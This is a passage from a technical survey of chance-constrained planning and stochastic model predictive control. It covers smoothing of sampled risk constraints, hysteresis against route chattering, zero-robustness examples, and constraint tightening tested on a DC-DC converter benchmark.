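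The violation rate of exactly 5.0% is due as much to the adjustment of t as to the smoothing. Each adjustment requires an estimate of the true risk, which the study could obtain because it drew its net loads from a known Gaussian distribution. An operator with a few hundred recorded forecast errors could not check a plan against a million new ones. On the largest grid, with high variability and only 100 scenarios, one of the ten runs produced a plan that broke the limits 7.9% of the time, even after the adjustment.

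With more scenarios, the cost depends less on which scenarios are sampled. On the largest grid with high variability, the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive of the ten solutions fell from $926 with 100 scenarios to $91 with 1,000. The average computation time rose from 50 seconds to 36 minutes, which is too long for real-time use. The study does not compare the outputs of individual generators, which could vary more than the cost. Henrion and Römisch showed that the best plan can be much more sensitive to an error in the distribution than the best cost is.

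### A function that never undercounts

Γ counts a scenario just past the limit as partly safe, so the smoothed constraint can accept a plan that breaks the sampled one. Cao and Zavala (2020), in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*, use an S-shaped function that always errs on the side of caution:

ψ(z) = max{0, 2(1 + μ)/(μ + e^(−τz)) − 1}.

Here z is the violation, and the parameters μ and τ control how closely ψ follows a sharp step. The planner requires the average of ψ(C(x, ξ)) to be at most ε. Every violation counts as at least 1 and near misses count as a fraction, so the average is never below the true risk. For the cart with μ = 100 and τ = 10 per metre, a stop 30 centimetres short of the line counts as 0.68 of a violation, and one more than 46 centimetres short counts as zero. As a result, the cart aims about a third of a metre shorter than the 1%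 limit requires.

Raising μ and τ reduces the caution. In an earlier version of the paper, Cao and Zavala prove that the smoothed risk exceeds the true risk by at most

L log(2 + μ)/τ + 2/μ,

where L is the highest value of the probability density of C. Suppose the cart's engineers want this bound to be 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the risk limit. With μ = 4,000, they need τ of about 6,600 per metre. Near misses then count only within 1.3 millimetres of the line, and a batch of 500 samples will usually have none there. The bound is pessimistic for the cart, whose target lies where the density is far below L, but it shows how accuracy pushes the function back towards a staircase. Cao and Zavala warn that the approximation becomes numerically unstable as it approaches the sharp step.

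They work around this by starting with a gently sloping function and making it steeper in stages. If τ grows in proportion to 1 + μ, every plan that is feasible at one stage is also feasible at the next, so the solver can start each stage from the previous solution. The first stage uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which requires the average violation in the worst ε share of cases to be at most zero. CVaR is convex whenever the underlying constraints are, which makes it easy to optimise, but it is cautious. It would stop the cart 34 centimetres short of the point that the 1% limit allows, with a true risk of 0.39%.

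Van Ackooij, Morales-Poblete and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating inequality systems within probability functions* that this kind of caution can leave no feasible plan. For example, under CVaR the storeroom robot may use the gap only while σ is below 0.346 metres, although the real 1% limit allows it to do so up to 0.388 metres. If the storeroom had no detour, the robot would have no feasible plan under CVaR for σ between those two values, and a staged method that starts from the CVaR plan would have no starting point.

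Van Ackooij and colleagues approximate the constraint inside the probability without smoothing the probability itself. They replace the true constraint g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 with simpler constraints that approximate it increasingly well, for example by using flat surfaces in place of a curved one. Each simplified problem still has a chance constraint, so its solution is a plan that meets a slightly different constraint with the required probability. The simpler functions never exceed g, so they overstate the probability that the plan is safe. A plan that passes the simplified test can therefore fail the real one, and the error shrinks only as the approximation improves.

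If the noise is Gaussian or belongs to a related family, the planner may not need to smooth the count. A Gaussian vector is the product of a random direction and a random distance. For each sampled direction, a formula gives the probability that the distance is too short to break a limit. This probability usually changes gradually with the plan, so the average over directions has no steps. *Continuous stochastic gradient and spherical radial decomposition* (Bernhard, Heitsch and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with a method that reuses gradient samples from earlier iterations, and applies it to gas networks. On small test problems, the median solution met its probability level, but individual runs landed up to 2% above or below it. The method adds a penalty to the cost when a plan misses the level, so slight violations are possible.

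### Smoothing and plan jumps

Smoothing works well on the grid because the kinks are artefacts of sampling. If the operator fixes each generator's share of the imbalance in advance, all the limits are jointly linear in the planned outputs and the forecast errors. By Prékopa's theorem, the true feasible set is then convex when the errors are Gaussian. If the operator also chooses the shares, the theorem no longer applies, because the shares multiply the random imbalance. Choosing which stations to start would divide the feasible set again, since a station is either running or not.

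The shelves in the storeroom are real obstacles, and smoothing does not remove them. If the planner counts collisions in the gap using a smoothing width of 10 centimetres, the robot switches to the detour at σ = 0.386 metres instead of 0.388, and the cost still jumps from 10 to 25. A smoothed estimate of the risk varies less between samples, so a robot that replans might switch back and forth less often, but the two routes are as far apart as before.

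Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter solved a nonconvex problem that shows the same limitation. Its cost curve appears to have two true low points, at x ≈ 1.8 and x ≈ −0.8. They ran the solver from ten starting points, using 1,000 samples. With a wide smoothing function, it ended at one of the two low points, depending on where it started. With a function a tenth as wide, three of the ten runs stopped at false low points created by the sample, and the average number of iterations rose from 8.2 to 11.6. Smoothing can therefore remove false low points but cannot merge true ones. If new data changed which of the two was lower, the best plan would still jump from one to the other.

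A solver of this kind may also fail to switch routes when it should, because it searches only near its current plan. If that plan goes through the gap, small improvements cannot turn it into the detour, and when the gap becomes too risky the solver may stop there and report that no feasible plan exists. Engineers can avoid this by running the solver once from each route and comparing the results, provided they know what the routes are.

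### A price on risk

A price on risk, λ, changes what happens to the cost at the switch. The planner drops the limit and minimizes

travel cost + λ × probability of collision.

With λ = 1500, the gap costs 10 + 1500p at risk p, and the detour costs 25. The two are equal at p = 1%, so the robot switches at the same σ as it did under the 1% limit, and the plan jumps just as far. The minimized cost, however, no longer jumps. It is 24.94 when the gap's risk is 0.996%, and 25 once the risk rises above 1% and the robot takes the detour.

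Each route's total cost changes gradually with σ. In general, the lower of two gradually changing costs also changes gradually, even when a different route becomes the cheaper one. Under a hard limit, however, the planner takes the lowest cost among the permitted routes, and that minimum can jump when a route is no longer permitted.

A small error in the estimated risk therefore adds little to the total cost. If the robot misjudges the gap's risk by 0.05 percentage points, it may choose the wrong route, but only when the two routes' total costs are within 1500 × 0.0005 = 0.75 of each other. An error of 0.31 points, the standard error of 1,000 simulations, adds at most 4.65.

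This holds only if a collision costs about 1500. The robot with the price and the robot with the limit drive the same routes and have the same collisions, so using a price does not make the robot safer. If a collision actually costs 15,000, a trip through the gap at nearly 1% risk costs about 160 on average, and a robot that uses a price of 1500 loses about 135 by not taking the detour.

A fixed penalty on risk also does not guarantee a limit on that risk. If a blocked aisle raises the cost of the detour from 25 to 40, the robot with λ = 1500 accepts the gap up to a risk of 2%, while the robot with the risk limit still rejects it above 1%. A risk limit can select some plans that no fixed penalty can, as the Mars landing case shows.

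Chattering can still occur with a penalty, because the robot switches routes at an estimated risk of 1%. Each change of route after the robot has set off adds travel, and neither the limit nor the penalty accounts for this unless the planner also penalizes switching.

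## A vehicle passing an obstacle with noisy measurements

A robot that re-estimates its risk at every step can keep changing its route even when nothing in the storeroom changes. The same chattering occurs in controllers that compute no probabilities. *Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, 2007) studies a vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side and measures its own position with some error. The vehicle's controller has no risk limit, so the results don't show how often a chance-constrained controller breaks its limit. But the two problems share a cause of chattering. In both, the feasible set is split into pieces, and noise affects the quantity that selects one of them.

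### How small errors hold a vehicle at the dividing line

A vehicle with exact measurements would pass the obstacle on the left from some positions and on the right from others, with a line dividing the two regions. If the vehicle moves at 1 metre per second at most and the controller measures and replans ten times a second, the vehicle travels at most 10 centimetres between measurements. Tuna and colleagues prove that, in this case, measurement errors of less than 10 centimetres can keep the vehicle within 10 centimetres of the line for as long as the errors continue.

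When the vehicle is at a point A on the left side, less than 10 centimetres from the line, some point B on the right side is less than 10 centimetres from A. A measurement error of that size can make the vehicle appear to be at B, and the controller then gives the command that suits B. If the resulting move carries the vehicle across the line, it has travelled at most 10 centimetres, so it is still within 10 centimetres of the line. If the vehicle stays on the left, it can be compared with one that really started at B, which makes the same move and stays on the right. The two end points are as far apart as A and B were, and the line runs between them, so the real vehicle is again within 10 centimetres of the line. If later errors keep repeating this, the vehicle either never gets past the obstacle or runs into it.

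With 100 measurements a second, errors of 1 centimetre are enough. *Nonconvex Optimization and Robustness in Realtime Model Predictive Control* (DeHaan and Guay, 2006) shows that errors of any size are enough when a controller replans continuously. The argument applies to every controller whose command depends only on the latest measurement, including standard MPC. It does not apply to a vehicle steering towards a single target, because there is no dividing line. That vehicle ends up within a distance of the target proportional to the largest error, however fast the controller samples.

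### Crashes and switches in simulation

The proof relies on errors that work against the vehicle at every step, which random errors seldom do, so Tuna and colleagues also simulated random errors. Their vehicle moves forward at one unit of distance per unit of time while moving up or down at the same speed. The obstacle is one unit high and centred at height zero. The vehicle starts 1.5 units in front of it, at a random height near zero, and must be above 0.5 or below −0.5 when it arrives. Each height measurement has a uniformly distributed error of up to 0.8 in either direction.

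Without hysteresis, the controller steers up when the reading is positive and down when it is negative. With hysteresis, it uses one cutoff to leave a plan and a different one to return to it. Here, the two cutoffs are equally far above and below zero. A vehicle heading down turns up only when the reading exceeds the upper cutoff, and a vehicle heading up turns down only when the reading falls below the lower one. The table gives the number of crashes in 50,000 runs and the average number of switches per run.

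| Spacing between the cutoffs | Sampling period 0.1 | Sampling period 0.01 | Sampling period 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hysteresis) | 5,110 crashes; 2.6 switches | 5,927; 26 | 6,125; 263 |
| 0.5 | 1,575; 1.1 | 2,549; 10 | 2,638; 101 |
| 1.0 | 47; 0.46 | 241; 2.1 | 298; 18 |
| 1.25 | 1; 0.34 | 6; 0.73 | 17; 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 0; 0.25 | 0; 0.42 | 0; 0.54 |

Without hysteresis, sampling 100 times as often multiplies the switches by 100 but raises the crashes by only a fifth, because fast sampling averages out the noise. At a height y above the centre, the reading is positive with probability (0.8 + y)/1.6, so under fast sampling the vehicle drifts upwards at an average speed of y/0.8. Its height grows by a factor of e^(1.5/0.8), or about 6.5, before it reaches the obstacle. It crashes only if it started within about 0.08 of the centre line, and even faster sampling does not widen that strip.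 With slow sampling, the steps are larger, so a few readings with the same sign can carry the vehicle out of the strip.

Fast sampling thus makes random noise somewhat more dangerous and the steering far busier. With a spacing of 1.0, it affects safety more, raising crashes from 47 to 298.

### The spacing and the noise it tolerates

The spacing follows from the controller's two cost functions. A plan to pass below the obstacle costs e^y at each step, and a plan to pass above it costs e^(−y). Heading down from height y with sampling period T, the vehicle is at heights y, y − T, y − 2T and so on, so the lower plan costs

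V₁ = e^y (1 + e^(−T) + e^(−2T) + …).

By symmetry, the upper plan costs V₂ = e^(−y) times the same sum. The controller keeps its current plan unless that plan costs more than μ times as much as the other, where μ is a number above 1. The sums cancel in the ratio V₁/V₂, which equals e^(2y). The vehicle therefore gives up the lower plan when y exceeds ½ ln μ, and the upper plan when y falls below −½ ln μ. The spacing s between the two cutoffs is

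s = ln μ.

A spacing of 1.0 corresponds to μ = 2.72, and 1.5 to μ = 4.48. Neither the sampling period nor the number of steps in the plan affects the spacing.

If the measurement error never exceeds s/2, the vehicle changes direction at most once. It turns up only after a reading above s/2, which means its true height is above zero. It then climbs, so no later reading can fall below −s/2, as it would have to for the vehicle to turn down again. If the sign of the first reading sets the first direction, the vehicle starts at most s/2 on the wrong side of the centre. It then travels at most s/2 to reach the centre and another 0.5 to clear the obstacle. Tuna and colleagues therefore guarantee that noise causes no crash if the error is at most s/2 and the vehicle starts more than (1 + s)/2 units from the obstacle.

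This guarantee does not cover the best row of the table. At that row's spacing of 1.5, it allows errors of up to 0.75, but the simulated errors reach 0.8, so it would need a spacing of at least 1.6. A vehicle heading up can still wrongly turn back while it is less than 0.05 above the centre line, though a crash would take several such turns in one run. There were no crashes in 50,000 runs, which is consistent with a crash rate of up to about 0.006% at 95% confidence.

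The spacing is limited because the vehicle needs room to complete the manoeuvre it has started. From 1.5 units away, the guarantee holds only for spacings below 2, so the error must stay below 1. From 1 unit away, the error must stay below 0.5. Suppose the spacing is 1.5 and a vehicle heading down is at height 0.7. It is already clear of the obstacle, but the controller keeps steering it down because 0.7 is below the cutoff of 0.75. It needs another 1.2 units to get clear below the obstacle, so it crashes if the obstacle is only 1 unit away. Tuna and colleagues warn that too large a μ makes a system "obstinate rather than decisive", slows the approach to the target and can leave the controller unable to respond to a real change in conditions.

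### Remembering the last plan

A simpler way to get away from the dividing line is to carry out several steps of each plan before measuring again, but the vehicle then cannot react to anything that happens between measurements. Tuna and colleagues propose a compromise in which the controller measures at every step but stores the next M moves of its last plan. Each time, it computes the cost V of the best plan overall and the cost W of the best plan that begins with the stored moves. It keeps the stored moves if W ≤ μV and adopts the new plan otherwise.

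In one test, an obstacle moves sideways to stay between a vehicle and its target. Under standard MPC, the vehicle sets off to the right and the obstacle follows one step later. Passing on the left then has the lower objective value, so the vehicle turns back, and it never gets past. With five stored moves and μ = 1.4, the vehicle keeps to the right and reaches the target. The obstacle's movement acts like a large error in the measured position of a fixed obstacle.

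The memory controller, which stores past moves, needs only a small change to a standard controller, while the hysteresis controller needs a separate cost function for each side of the obstacle. But the memory controller's settings are harder to choose, because a longer memory or a larger μ does not always make it more robust. With hysteresis, a larger μ never reduces robustness. Tuna and colleagues call their findings preliminary and did not study the drawbacks of either method in detail.

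### Several obstacles

Each additional obstacle doubles the number of combinations of passing sides. The ship planner in *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) solves a problem for each combination in every control period and picks the feasible result with the lowest objective value. Four ships whose passing side matters require 16 solutions. To address this growth, *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a model to choose the sides. Picking the lowest objective value ignores the sides chosen one period earlier unless the objective includes a term for them. Without such a term, when two combinations have nearly the same objective value, small errors in the tracked positions of other ships can switch the plan, just as errors in the height reading do.

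*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) does add such a term, for several robots moving through a crowded space. Whenever a new plan changes the side on which a robot passes, the planner adds a fixed penalty to the plan's cost. It keeps the previous combination of sides unless another has a lower cost even with the penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more often the robots change sides during a run. This is hysteresis with a fixed cost difference instead of Tuna and colleagues' ratio μ, and setting the penalty too high has the same drawback as setting μ too high.

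The planner also gives up the previous combination as soon as that combination becomes infeasible. This exception is the main difficulty for a chance-constrained controller.

### Hysteresis on the risk of the gap

The storeroom robot abandons the gap for the detour when the gap's estimated risk exceeds 1%. Similarly, a controller in a chemical plant has to abandon a profitable plan for a less profitable one when the first comes close to violating a constraint. DeHaan and Guay list this situation among the main causes of chattering in such plants. They suggest improving several plans in parallel and switching only when another plan has a lower cost by a set factor. In their simulation, a reactor has to warm up without entering a forbidden range of pressure and temperature. The controller starts with a plan that passes above the range and switches once, in time to pass below it.

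A factor on cost does not stop the storeroom robot from chattering. DeHaan and Guay assign an infinite cost to a plan that violates a constraint, so the robot leaves the gap as soon as the estimate exceeds 1%. When the estimate drops back to 0.99%, the gap again costs 10, compared with 25 for the detour. The robot then returns at once if the factor is below 2.5. If the factor is 2.5 or more, it never returns, however safe the gap becomes.

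The two cutoffs therefore have to apply to the risk. Suppose the robot leaves the gap when its estimated risk exceeds 1.0% and returns only when the estimate falls below 0.8%. These risks correspond to σ = 0.388 and 0.377 metres, and the robot does not switch while its estimate of σ is between them. If successive estimates are 0.386, 0.389, 0.387, 0.390 and 0.386 metres, a robot with a single cutoff at 1.0% changes its route four times. With two cutoffs, it moves to the detour at the second estimate and stays there.

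Whether the band is wide enough depends on the noise in the estimate. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the gap's true risk is 0.95% and the robot runs new simulations at each of 20 steps.

| Simulations per step | Cutoffs | Average number of switches | Share of steps with the detour as the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% only | 8.7 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% and 0.8% | 5.8 | 55% |
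| 10,000 | 1.0% only | 7.7 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% and 0.8% | 2.1 | 76% |

With 1,000 simulations, the standard error of 0.31 percentage points is larger than the band of 0.2 points, so hysteresis prevents only a third of the switches. With 10,000 simulations, it prevents almost three quarters, but the robot plans the detour most of the time even though the gap meets the limit. One high estimate is enough to make the robot switch to the detour, and because the gap's risk is 0.95%, the estimates are rarely low enough to make it switch back.

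Tuna and colleagues could centre their hysteresis band on the dividing line. The storeroom robot cannot, because if its cutoff for leaving the gap were above 1.0%, it could keep a plan whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. Its whole band has to lie on the safe side, so hysteresis always favours the detour.

A robot that penalises risk instead of limiting it has no limit to break, so its switching band can extend to both sides of 1%. If the penalty weight is again λ = 1500 and the robot switches only when the other route's total, including the risk penalty, is lower by a factor of 1.136, it returns to the gap when the estimated risk is below 0.8% and leaves it when the estimate is above 1.23%. With 1,000 simulations per step, it then switches about four times and plans the detour in 38% of the steps. Another remedy, covered in the Mars landing case, is a randomised policy that chooses between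 the routes by a weighted coin toss.

### Hard constraints that leave no robustness

In Tuna and colleagues' problem, the error needed to hold the vehicle at the line shrinks with the sampling period but stays above zero at any fixed period. With hard constraints, the error needed to make a controller fail can be zero. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) constructs controllers that reach their target without disturbances but fail under arbitrarily small ones. In an earlier conference paper by the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), the disturbances keep the machine far from its target while feasible plans exist at every step, so the operator gets no warning from a constraint violation.

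The examples involve constraints on the machine's state, or a short planning horizon combined with a requirement on where the plan must end. Linear systems with convex constraints do not have this problem. The 2003 paper also states that the problem can occur only if both the lowest cost and the controller's command jump somewhere inside the region where feasible plans exist. The storeroom robot meets this condition where it switches from the gap to the detour. The warning extends to chance-constrained controllers because, once a planner replaces a chance constraint with its deterministic equivalent, the risk limit acts as a hard constraint on the planned state.

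Later work looked for conditions that rule out such failures. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024) review this history in *Beyond inherent robustness*. Researchers proved in the 1990s that a continuous control law is enough, and Grimm and colleagues showed in 2004 that a continuous optimal cost function is also enough. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, studied controllers that do not find the best plan in the time available. They had to assume, only for problems with hard state constraints, that after a small change in the state, a small change to the plan makes it feasible again. This assumption resembles Römisch and Schultz's condition, and in the storeroom it fails in the same place, where the gap's risk crosses 1%.

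Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, allow the lowest achievable cost to jump as the state changes. Their controller starts each search from the previous plan, shifted by one step, and accepts only plans that cost no more than this starting plan. It keeps hard limits on the commands and on the plan's final state, but turns other state constraints into penalties in the cost, because a disturbance can push the machine to a state from which no plan satisfies them. They prove that if disturbances and measurement errors are small enough, the controller keeps the machine within a correspondingly small distance of its target.

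Their example has a single number x as its state, which the controller has to bring to zero:

next x = x × (5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²)), with the command u between 0 and 1.

Without any command, a state x slightly above 1 settles at 1 and never reaches zero. The controller has to push it up past 3.41, and from there it drops to within 0.5 of zero in one step. With a two-step plan, the controller lets the state coast when x is below 0.655 and pushes when x is slightly above that. The lowest cost jumps from about 3.3 to 23.2 at this switch, but the controller is still robust. From 0.655, coasting takes the state to 0.586 and pushing takes it to 3.41. Both points are at least about 0.07 from the switch, so a measurement error much smaller than that cannot hold the state there. Under fast sampling, Tuna and colleagues' vehicle moves only a short distance per step, so a small error can hold it near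 its switch.

A jump in the lowest cost is therefore necessary but not sufficient for zero robustness. Rawlings (2025) makes the same point in his lecture *Nonlinear model predictive control*. He also extends the result to equipment that is either on or off, such as a bank of chillers. In *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Griffith and Biegler took three of the published failures and obtained robust controllers by replacing the hard constraints with penalties.

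A chance-constrained controller can use a penalty on risk, but this does not enforce the risk limit. This kind of robustness also does not rule out chattering on the way to the target. Allan and colleagues prove only that disturbances up to some positive size are tolerable. They do not compute that size for a given machine, and they note that it may shrink as the set of permitted starting states grows.

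## Bounded disturbances and tightened limits: a voltage converter

A controller can meet its risk limit at every step and still arrive at a state from which no plan meets it. Suppose that the temperature x of a chemical reactor doubles from one step to the next unless the controller cools it. The command u can lower the result by at most 11.2, and a disturbance w, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, adds to it:

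next x = 2x + u + w, with u ≥ −11.2.

A hotter reactor produces more, so the controller targets the highest temperature it can. The chance constraint allows x to exceed 10 with a probability of at most 20%.

Let m = 2x + u be the planned temperature. For m between 9 and 11, the probability of exceeding 10 is (m − 9)/2, so the controller can plan for a temperature of up to 9.4. The actual temperature is then between 8.4 and 10.4. The table shows what full cooling can achieve from there and from higher temperatures.

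| Temperature now | Lowest planned temperature | Lowest risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 9.2 | 10% |
| 10.3 | 9.4 | 20% |
| 10.4 | 9.6 | 30% |
| 10.6 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 11.0 | 10.8 | 90% |

Above 10.3, no feasible action exists. A plan of 9.4 leads there if w exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 5%. A controller that aims at 9.4 at every step has a 64% chance of running out of feasible actions at least once in 20 steps. The reactor usually cools down again afterwards, but several large upward disturbances in a row can heat it further, and above 12.2 it heats up whatever the disturbance.

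The controller loses feasibility because it evaluates the same plan's risk twice with different information. Before the first step, it can plan to aim for 9.39 in the second step, or to cool fully if 9.39 is out of reach. Averaged over the first disturbance, the risk at the second step is 19.8%, which the limit permits. If the first disturbance is then the largest possible, the reactor is at 10.4 and the same plan has a risk of 30%, which exceeds the limit. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues, 2015) gives this as the reason chance-constrained MPC can become infeasible.

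Tightening the constraint solves the problem. If the controller never plans a temperature above 9.2, the actual temperature never exceeds 10.2. Full cooling from 10.2 brings the planned temperature back to 9.2, so a feasible action exists at every later step. A bound of 9.3 would guarantee a feasible action only at the next step, because the temperature could reach 10.3, from which the lowest possible planned temperature is 9.4.

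The tighter bound lowers the actual risk to 10%, half the 20% limit. No rule can use the other half and still guarantee feasibility. Once the temperature is above 10.2, a series of disturbances close to 1 roughly doubles the excess over 10.2 at each step until no feasible action remains. If the command could lower the temperature by 11.4 instead of 11.2, the controller could return to 9.4 even from 10.4 and use the full 20% indefinitely.

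### Margins for the plan and a condition on its first step

Lorenzen and colleagues solve this problem for linear systems with several state variables and hard limits on the commands. They assume that the disturbances are independent from step to step and have a known maximum size. Like Ono and colleagues' planner, their method uses feedback to correct deviations from the plan. The remaining error doesn't depend on the plan, so engineers can compute its distribution and all the resulting margins before the controller starts.

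At each predicted step, the planned state keeps a margin from each limit, as the cart did from its line. In the reactor, the margin one step ahead is 0.6, which gives the bound of 9.4. Planned commands also need a margin, because the feedback correction uses part of the available range. Some earlier schemes reserved enough range for the worst disturbances. Lorenzen and colleagues reserve only enough for most disturbances, because the controller will replan before it carries out the later commands. The current command needs no margin and always respects the real limit.

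The planned state at the end of the horizon must lie in a terminal set. From any state in this set, a fixed linear rule would meet all the constraints at every later step, whatever the disturbances. This condition also includes a margin, so that the actual state reaches the set with a chosen probability.

These margins don't prevent the loss of feasibility, as the bound of 9.4 shows. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore add a condition on the first predicted step. Before the controller starts, engineers compute the set of states from which a plan exists. They remove every state from which some disturbance could push the system out of the set despite the best command, and they repeat this with the smaller set until no more states are removed. In the reactor, the upper end of the set moves from 10.3 to 10.25, then to 10.225, and so on towards 10.2. The controller must then choose a first step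 that keeps the system inside the final set under every possible disturbance. For the reactor, this condition is the bound of 9.2.

Older schemes achieved recursive feasibility by computing the margin for each predicted step as if all disturbances before the last one would take their worst values. The old plan then remains feasible at the next step, whatever disturbance occurs. This is stricter than necessary, because the controller only needs some feasible plan, which may be a new one. *An Improved Constraint-Tightening Approach for Stochastic MPC* (Lorenzen, Allgöwer and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, lets the designer choose the largest probability with which the old plan may become infeasible. A value of 0 gives the older schemes, and a value of 1 gives a scheme by Korda and colleagues that requires only that a feasible plan exist. Even small values above 0 make the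 feasible region much larger.

Lorenzen and colleagues prove that a controller that starts inside the final set has a feasible plan and meets its chance constraints and command limits at every later step. They also bound the long-run average cost. With probability one, the state approaches the small region in which the linear rule alone would keep it, and the bound there is the same as for the linear rule without constraints. The state may take longer to get there than under the older schemes.

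All of this depends on the assumed maximum disturbance. If w in the reactor can reach 1.05 instead of 1, the bound of 9.2 is too high and the engineers have to lower it to 9.1. Fiacchini and colleagues point out that no margin can guarantee feasibility from the measured state when disturbances have no maximum, as with Gaussian ones.

### The converter benchmark

Lorenzen and colleagues tested their method on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one direct voltage into another. Its state consists of the deviations of a current, x₁, and a voltage, x₂, from their target values:

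next x₁ = x₁ + 0.0075x₂ + 4.798u + w₁
next x₂ = −0.143x₁ + 0.996x₂ + 0.115u + w₂

The disturbances are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.04, cut off at a length of 0.141. The controller plans eight steps ahead and must keep x₁ at or below 2 with at least 80% probability, so ε is 20%. It starts from x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 2.8.

The objective weights x₂ ten times as heavily as x₁, and a positive x₁ pulls x₂ down at each step. The best plan therefore keeps x₁ close to its limit until x₂ has fallen, so the size of the margin affects the plan. Allowing up to a 20% chance of violating the limit requires a margin of about 0.034 one step ahead, while guarding against the worst disturbance requires 0.141.

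In 10,000 simulated runs, x₁ exceeded the limit in 20% of the first six steps, exactly the permitted rate. The rate was 14.4% for an earlier method by Cannon, Kouvaritakis, Raković and Cheng, and robust MPC, which plans for the worst case, had no violations. The linear rule without constraints exceeded the limit in all of the first three steps. Lorenzen and colleagues report a lower cost than the earlier method's but give no figures.

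The description of this test includes no limit on the command. Without one, the controller can always bring x₁ down in a single step, so it should almost always have a feasible plan. The result shows that the margins are no larger than necessary when the controller runs along its limit, but not that the condition on the first step has no drawback. In the reactor, that condition takes up half of the allowance.

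A second test limits the command to 0.2 in either direction and adds a lower limit on x₁ and limits on x₂, each with ε = 20%. Lorenzen and colleagues compared the regions from which each controller has a feasible plan. The region for their controller is 1.7 times as large as that for the older stochastic scheme and 3.4 times as large as that for robust MPC. They don't report violation rates for this test.

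The example comes from *Stochastic Tubes in Model Predictive Control With Probabilistic Constraints* (2010), by Cannon and co-authors. A tube is a series of regions around the planned path that contain the actual state with a chosen probability. The paper's tubes have a fixed shape but vary in size, and most of the computation takes place before the controller starts. Lazar and colleagues had already used a nonlinear version of the circuit model in work on MPC without chance constraints. *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021) identifies the circuit as a buck-boost converter, which can raise or lower the voltage.

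The converter has since become a standard test, but its settings vary between papers, so their violation rates are not directly comparable. *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses the same two equations with a limit of zero on x₁. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) uses the same equations with a 10% risk limit and a noise variance about 60 times as large as in the test by Lorenzen and colleagues.

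### Why the violation rate falls below the limit

*A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) tested the nonlinear converter with a constraint on its electric power, required to hold with at least 80% probability. The constraint held in 95% of 14,000 simulated steps. The violation rate was therefore only about a quarter of the 20% allowed, partly because the paper's margin is conservative and partly because the constraint didn't limit the controller in every state.

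Engineers need larger margins when they don't know the distribution of the disturbances. If they know only the variance, they can use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large error for every distribution with that variance. For ε = 20%, it requires a margin of 2 standard deviations, while a Gaussian error needs only 0.84. If the error is Gaussian, a controller with the larger margin breaks its limit 2.3% of the time.

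Several constraints can also share an allowance for violations badly. Lorenzen and colleagues give an example in which x must stay between −1 and 1 with a probability of 95%, and the error has a skewed distribution with a long tail only on the upper side. A common method is to find the shortest interval that contains 95% of the errors and protect against every error inside it. Here the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.27, so the plan must stay between −0.8 and 0.73. Almost all of the remaining 5% lies in the upper tail, so the controller uses its full allowance if the objective pushes x upwards. If the objective pushes x downwards, the controller almost never breaks the limit and performs no better than robust MPC.

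More data and newer information can reduce some of this caution. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* computes its margins from recorded disturbances. Under mild assumptions, the error falls within the region used to set the margins with a probability that exceeds the target by at most 1/(M + 1), where M is the number of recorded runs. With 999 runs, the excess is at most 0.1 percentage points, although converting this region into separate margins for each time point can add more caution. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) recomputes the predicted probabilities from the latest information at every step and reports less caution and a lower cost in a numerical example.

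Exact margins would still leave part of the allowed risk unused when the controller has no reason to approach its limit. Suppose a building's heating runs close to the comfort limit for six hours a day, with a 5% risk of violating it in each of those hours and none in the others. The temperature is then outside the comfort range 1.25% of the time. A limit on each hour does not let the controller use the remaining 3.75% in other hours.

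Whether this is a loss depends on what the limit is for. Driving safely all morning should not entitle a robot to collide more often in the afternoon. But for comfort in buildings, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, cite a European standard that permits a building to be outside its comfort range 5% of the time on average. A controller that takes a 20% risk in each of the six hours meets such a standard in expectation.

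### Adapting the margin to past violations

A controller can use an average allowance by counting its violations and adjusting its margins. Shi and Jones describe two earlier methods of this kind. Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues proposed one in 2012 that changes the constraints according to the average number of violations so far. Oldewurtel, Sturzenegger and colleagues proposed another in 2013 that tightens the margins when the observed average rises and loosens them when it falls. Their guarantee covers only the long-run average, and only linear systems that the controller can steer to any state in one step.

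Shi and Jones's own controller keeps a running score a. After each step t, it applies the update

a_t = a_(t−1) + η(ε − v_t),

where v_t is 1 if the step broke the constraint and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With ε = 5%, a violation lowers the score 19 times as much as a quiet step raises it. Adding up the updates gives

average violation rate after t steps = ε + (a₀ − a_t)/(ηt).

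If the score never falls below its starting value, the average never exceeds ε. If the score merely stays above some fixed number, the average may exceed ε for a while, but the excess disappears in the long run.

The score determines how large a disturbance the planner prepares for. At 1 or above, the planner ignores disturbances, and at 0 or below, it prepares for the worst case. When one more violation would push the score below its permitted minimum, the controller must choose a command that prevents a violation at the next step under every possible disturbance. Shi and Jones prove that such a command always exists if the disturbances have a known maximum, even if they depend on one another and the model of their distribution is wrong.

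The comparison used a simulated system with two state variables, run for 1,000 steps with the same disturbances for every method. The table gives costs relative to a linear rule that ignores the constraints and breaks them 49% of the time.

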